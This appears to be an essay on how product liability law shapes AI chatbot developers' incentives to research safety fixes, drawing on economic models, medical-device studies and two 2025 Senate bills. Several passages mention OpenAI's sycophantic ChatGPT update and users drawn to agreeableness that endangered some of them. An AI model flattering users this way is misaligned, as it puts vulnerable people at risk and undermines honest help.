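Holding developers negligent for not doing research solves the problem only if courts can tell which research was worthwhile. In the example, successful research saves $90 million, which is the harm avoided minus the price of the fix. The research is worth doing if it costs less than $90 million multiplied by its chance of success. That limit is $45 million if the chance is one in two but only $18 million if it is one in five, in which case a developer would be right not to spend $20 million on the research.

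A court would have to estimate that chance years later, when jurors may already know the fix exists and may well think anybody would have found it. If they demand too much research, the developer will waste money. Suppose the research cost $60 million and courts wrongly treated skipping it as negligent. The developer would do the research, because it would spend $65 million on average instead of paying $100 million in damages, even though the total cost to society would rise to $115 million. Kaplow and Shavell, whose work Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe, similarly argued that negligence can produce too much research, because a company that meets the standard avoids all liability.

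#### Why an objective test is not enough

Courts in America and Europe often judge a maker by what experts in its field knew, regardless of what the maker knew. If a university team publishes the fix in the example, every developer has to install it for $10 million or risk paying $100 million. This gives developers a strong reason to read other people's research. But if nobody has done the research, experts don't know of the fix, and every developer meets the standard without it. The test then has the same effect as requiring only known fixes.

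Developers have more reason to invest in safety if the law also expects them to run their own tests, as the court in *Feldman* suggested makers might have to. The Texas statute's phrase "reasonably achievable scientific knowledge" could have a similar effect if courts read it to cover a fix that a sensible research programme would probably have found. California's consumer-expectations test is closer to the economists' strict liability because feasibility is irrelevant. Europe's development-risks defence excuses defects that could not have been discovered, but not known dangers that have no remedy, so it gives developers more reason to look for remedies than for new dangers.

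### When heavier liability discourages a recall

A court that judges a product with hindsight considers information that emerged after the maker sold it. This brings the law closer to strict liability and so gives makers more reason to do research before release, but it can give them less reason to do so afterward.

In *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar (2005) cites studies, including his own 1998 work, showing that liability for products that seemed safe at launch can keep safer products from reaching the market or staying on it. One difficulty is that a maker can do little to avoid liability for a defect it cannot anticipate. The 2005 paper itself considers a maker that starts to suspect a danger while people are already using the product. Withdrawing the product prevents future injuries, but it also looks like a confession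 and encourages people hurt earlier to sue.

Suppose, for example, that a developer privately learns that its chatbot is probably dangerous. Past users have suffered $60 million of harm. Running the chatbot for another year would cause $45 million more harm and give users $30 million of benefit, all of which the developer would collect in fees. The developer should withdraw the chatbot, since the additional harm exceeds the benefit. But only a third of the injured people will ever sue if it says nothing, while all of them will sue if it withdraws the chatbot. Staying quiet would therefore cost the developer $5 million, which is $35 million in damages (a third of the $105 million total harm) less $30 million in fees, while withdrawing would cost it $60 million.

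Doubling the damages further discourages the developer from doing the right thing and withdrawing. Staying quiet would then cost $40 million and withdrawing $120 million, so the difference rises from $55 million to $80 million. The developer also has less reason to pay for a study of the danger, because it would not want to act on the result.

Ben-Shahar gives two examples of how withdrawing a drug can lead to lawsuits. Nobody had sued over Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol before its recall, but within a year there were close to 15,000 suits. Merck faced thousands after it withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004. These examples show that a recall can be expensive, but not that either company delayed one for that reason. Some plaintiffs may have learned only from the recall that they had a valid claim.

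OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days and publicly explained what had gone wrong. That is consistent with the theory, because an update available so briefly could have harmed few people. A fault that had existed for two years would be harder to admit. Unlike a drug company, a chatbot developer can correct a fault in its next update without announcing it. This makes repair less risky for the company but leaves earlier victims and other developers uninformed.

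Ben-Shahar proposes limiting a maker's liability to offset the extra lawsuits, for instance through the rules of evidence. The court in *Ault* let jurors in strict liability cases hear about later repairs. It thought a mass producer would make such repairs anyway to avoid more lawsuits. That is plausible when most of the injuries are still to come, but much less so when most have already happened.

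### What happened when liability rose

The evidence comes mainly from manufacturing and medical devices, and much of it measures innovation in general rather than safety. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturers' liability costs with their spending on research and development. At the sample's average liability costs, liability increased research spending relative to firm size by 15%. It increased spending when liability costs were low or moderate but reduced it when they were very high.

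The sample was a snapshot of large American firms in the 1980s, so the result may arise partly because innovative firms attract more lawsuits. Viscusi later wrote that causality was hard to determine. He also found that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to sales. He took this as a sign that courts dislike novel technologies, but it could equally mean that new technologies hurt more people.

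#### A supplier that stopped supplying

Medical implants provide the clearest evidence that liability can suppress innovation. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied the polymer. Alarmed, other suppliers of polymers and silicone began to withdraw from the implant market.

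Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patenting of implants and other medical devices before and after 1990, using patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the litigation. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign polymer suppliers. This makes it less likely that falling patient demand alone explains the decline.

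Patenting by the polymer suppliers did not fall, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had not helped to design or make the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the value of avoiding any injuries.

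They suggest that AI may face the same problem, and the comparison is a good one. A few large companies supply language models to many small ones, including makers of companion and therapy apps. If an app maker goes bankrupt after a death, the family's lawyers will seek damages from the model's developer. The developer might then stop selling to all therapy apps, including the careful ones. However, a model is much less neutral than a polymer. Its developer decides how to train it and can often see how it behaves in conversations about suicide. A complete exemption would therefore remove liability from the company best able to improve the model.

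#### Lawsuits against the makers themselves

A more recent study is closer to the present lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that type. This lasted about seven years on average. Rivals making the same type of device also slowed down, but by less.

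The researchers confirmed the slowdown using two regulatory changes that had made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons unrelated to the firms' plans. The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, and the number of new products recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. The firms' patenting did not decline, and they filed more patents related to safety. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

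The safety finding is encouraging for supporters of stricter liability because it concerns injuries, not just research budgets. The slowdown is harder to interpret. Some of the delayed devices might have helped patients, and some of the delay may have come from legal advice. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers recommend caution about redesigning a product during litigation, because the new design can be used as evidence against the old one.

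These findings apply only partly to chatbots. A new medical device usually needs the FDA's permission, whereas OpenAI changed ChatGPT substantially within months of the Raines' lawsuit. A seven-year slowdown would also last longer than ChatGPT has existed. Galasso and Luo found that public access to the FDA's reports of device injuries significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits. Without such reports, lawsuits may put less pressure on chatbot developers than on device makers.

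#### Evidence on the European defence

Fondazione Rosselli's *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, which the European Commission funded under a 2002 contract, concludes that the development-risks defence plays a significant part in balancing innovation against consumer protection, and that abolishing it would be extremely costly. Its theory predicts that abolition would increase small improvements but reduce radical innovation and basic research.

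This conclusion rests mainly on theory, case studies and a survey of companies. Companies that benefit from a defence have an obvious reason to say they need it. The researchers could not make a proper statistical comparison because Finland and Luxembourg, which had rejected the defence, were too small a part of the market. But they found that insurance rates did not vary with how countries had implemented the Directive, which suggests that the defence made little difference to what insurers charged.

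The study also offered a compromise in which a maker would lose the defence if it had been negligent in assessing unknown risks or in acting to reduce them. This closely resembles the worked example's rule that skipping worthwhile research is negligent.

### Harm developers do not pay for

Strict liability works in the model because the developer pays for all the harm. Actual developers would pay for much less, partly because of how courts treat causation. Shavell points out that courts usually require a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the injury. Suppose 100 people in a group would have hurt themselves anyway, and a faulty chatbot raises the number to 140. The chance that it caused any one injury is 40 in 140, or 29%. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, all 140 people lose their suits and the developer pays nothing for the 40 extra injuries.

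Courts have sometimes awarded damages in proportion to the probability of causation. Each of the 140 people would then receive 29% of their loss, and the developer would pay for the equivalent of 40 injuries. This approach gives the developer the right incentive, but it compensates people the chatbot did not hurt and underpays those it did. Chat transcripts may also allow a court to distinguish some of the injuries the chatbot caused from those it did not.

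Many other injuries are too small to justify a lawsuit. Shavell gives an example in which an accident causes harm of 100 and suing costs 200. A precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1%. Nobody sues, so the company takes no precaution and society loses 100. If people did sue, the company would take the precaution, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would fall to 4. A chatbot that makes a million people slightly more isolated could do a great deal of harm without giving any of them a claim worth bringing. Suits by state attorneys general can partly fill this gap.

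### Benefits developers do not collect

Strict liability can also make a developer too cautious if the developer pays for the harm its chatbot does but earns nothing from much of the good. Suppose that talking to a chatbot stops 20 people from hurting themselves and leads five others to do so. The developer would pay for the five injuries and receive nothing for the 20 it prevented. It would save money by refusing such conversations, but 15 more people would be injured. Negligence avoids this problem if courts recognise that the conversations are worth having.

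A developer's research also benefits its rivals. Suppose five developers each cause a fifth of the harm in the earlier example, so each expects to pay $20 million under strict liability. Installing the fix would cost each of them $2 million. A developer that did the $20 million of research alone would face an average cost of 20 + (½ × 2) + (½ × 20), or $31 million, so it would be better off not doing the research. If all five shared the research, each would face an average cost of $15 million, and all would be better off. Even strict liability may therefore fail to produce research that is worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

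Hemel (2016) argues in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that courts should look beyond industry custom because an industry can fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution when no single firm has enough reason to find out whether it is worthwhile. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the precaution was a working radio that was already on sale. Hemel's argument adds that a whole industry may be behind because every firm is waiting for another to pay for the research. Joint research or public funding would address this problem more directly than a lawsuit against one developer.

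### Insurance and firms that cannot pay

A developer with liability insurance may still have reason to take care. Shavell explains that if an insurer can observe a company's precautions, it can charge careful companies less. If it can't observe them, it will usually sell only partial cover, so the company still bears some of the loss. An insurer that required long test conversations before covering a chatbot might influence the developer sooner than a court could.

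But insurance can weaken a company's reason to do research. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company may prefer not to know how dangerous its product is. Research could reveal that it faces the higher of two possible risks, and therefore higher costs, while the company can insure against that uncertainty without doing the research. Their result depends on companies being risk-averse, so it probably applies more to a start-up than to a very large developer.

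The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies. Such exclusions may give a rich developer more reason to prevent injuries, because it would have to pay for them itself, but people injured by a small developer's product may receive nothing.

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause also has less reason to prevent it. Suppose the $100 million of expected harm in the research example is a one-in-ten chance of $1 billion in claims. A start-up worth $50 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from skipping the research is only $5 million. It would not spend $20 million on the research even under strict liability. Compulsory insurance could help, since the insurer would bear the larger loss and charge the firm for it, but if no insurer will sell the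 cover, requiring it amounts to a ban.

### Two bills in Congress

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change developers' incentives in nearly opposite ways. Neither appears to have become law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act after a September 2025 hearing on chatbots. According to Husch Blackwell, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law. This would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. As introduced, the bill allowed claims for careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous products.

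The bill's effect on research would depend on what courts required claimants to prove. If claimants had to identify a safer design that already existed, a developer that had never looked for one would have a strong defense. Calling a chatbot a product does not solve that problem, but the bill would still strengthen incentives in places where claims now fail because courts regard software as a service.

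Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil claims over mistakes its AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish how the system works and its known limitations, and keep that information up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

Disclosure could help outside researchers look for fixes and professionals decide when not to rely on the system. But a developer that received the protection would have little financial reason to pay for the research in the worked example, because someone else would bear the harm. A duty to publish known failures could also discourage the developer from looking for new ones. To avoid this, Congress could make the protection depend on specified tests as well as disclosure.

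The RISE Act would not protect a developer from a lawsuit by Clara, the hypothetical user who injured herself after a three-week conversation, or by Adam Raine's parents, because no professional was involved in either case. Its approach makes more sense for professional use, since a doctor can check an answer before acting on it. Extending this approach to consumer chatbots would remove liability where users are least able to protect themselves.

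Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would object to both bills. He argues that general tort law can adapt to AI, and that legislators who write special rules for a new technology have to guess how it will develop. He also expects large technology companies to influence those rules in their favour. His argument is a good reason to be wary of detailed technical requirements, but a weaker objection to legislation that settles whether software is a product, a question judges have disagreed on for years.

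### Should liability be stricter?

In a well-known 2024 argument for stricter liability, the law professor Gabriel Weil said negligence is a poor way to control the risks of advanced AI because a claimant usually has to identify a specific precaution that the developer unreasonably failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, there may be no such precaution. Courts also seldom ask whether a company should have done more research or delayed the release. Weil would treat the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives and already carries strict liability.

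Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes, including some too large for any company to pay for. He therefore also proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. His criticism of negligence applies directly to chatbots that harm one user at a time, even if they don't obviously belong in the same category as explosives, because a developer that pays only for omitting known fixes has little reason to look for others.

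The strongest argument against strict liability is that it may not work as the theory predicts. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Viscusi argues that courts make unpredictable awards and treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones, which discourages new products that might be safer than existing ones. He cites a study by Rubin and Shepherd that linked limits on liability in American states to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. That study covered many kinds of accident and several kinds of reform, so it is weak evidence about chatbots, but it does suggest that more liability does not always mean more safety.

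Polinsky and Shavell (2010) are similarly sceptical, arguing that liability for many widely sold products is often not worth its cost where market forces and regulation already encourage safety. They later stressed that they had not proposed abolishing it for all such products. Their argument is weaker for chatbots because no federal agency approves a general-purpose chatbot before release, and users may favour the agreeableness that endangers some of them, as they did in OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update.

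Henderson and colleagues reject both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage targeted investment in safety. For general-purpose chatbots, the most promising way to do that is probably to treat skipping clearly worthwhile research as negligence. Developers would not be liable for every injury among people their chatbots mostly help, but they would no longer benefit from remaining ignorant. Courts would find this standard harder to apply than strict liability, but they could start with easy cases, such as a developer that never tested a long conversation about suicide.

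A rule requiring reasonable research would also change how a developer's internal records affect its case. If the law requires only known fixes, records of worrying test results mainly help the claimant by showing what the developer knew. Under a duty to research, those records may be the developer's best evidence that it looked for a remedy, and it would struggle to explain having none.
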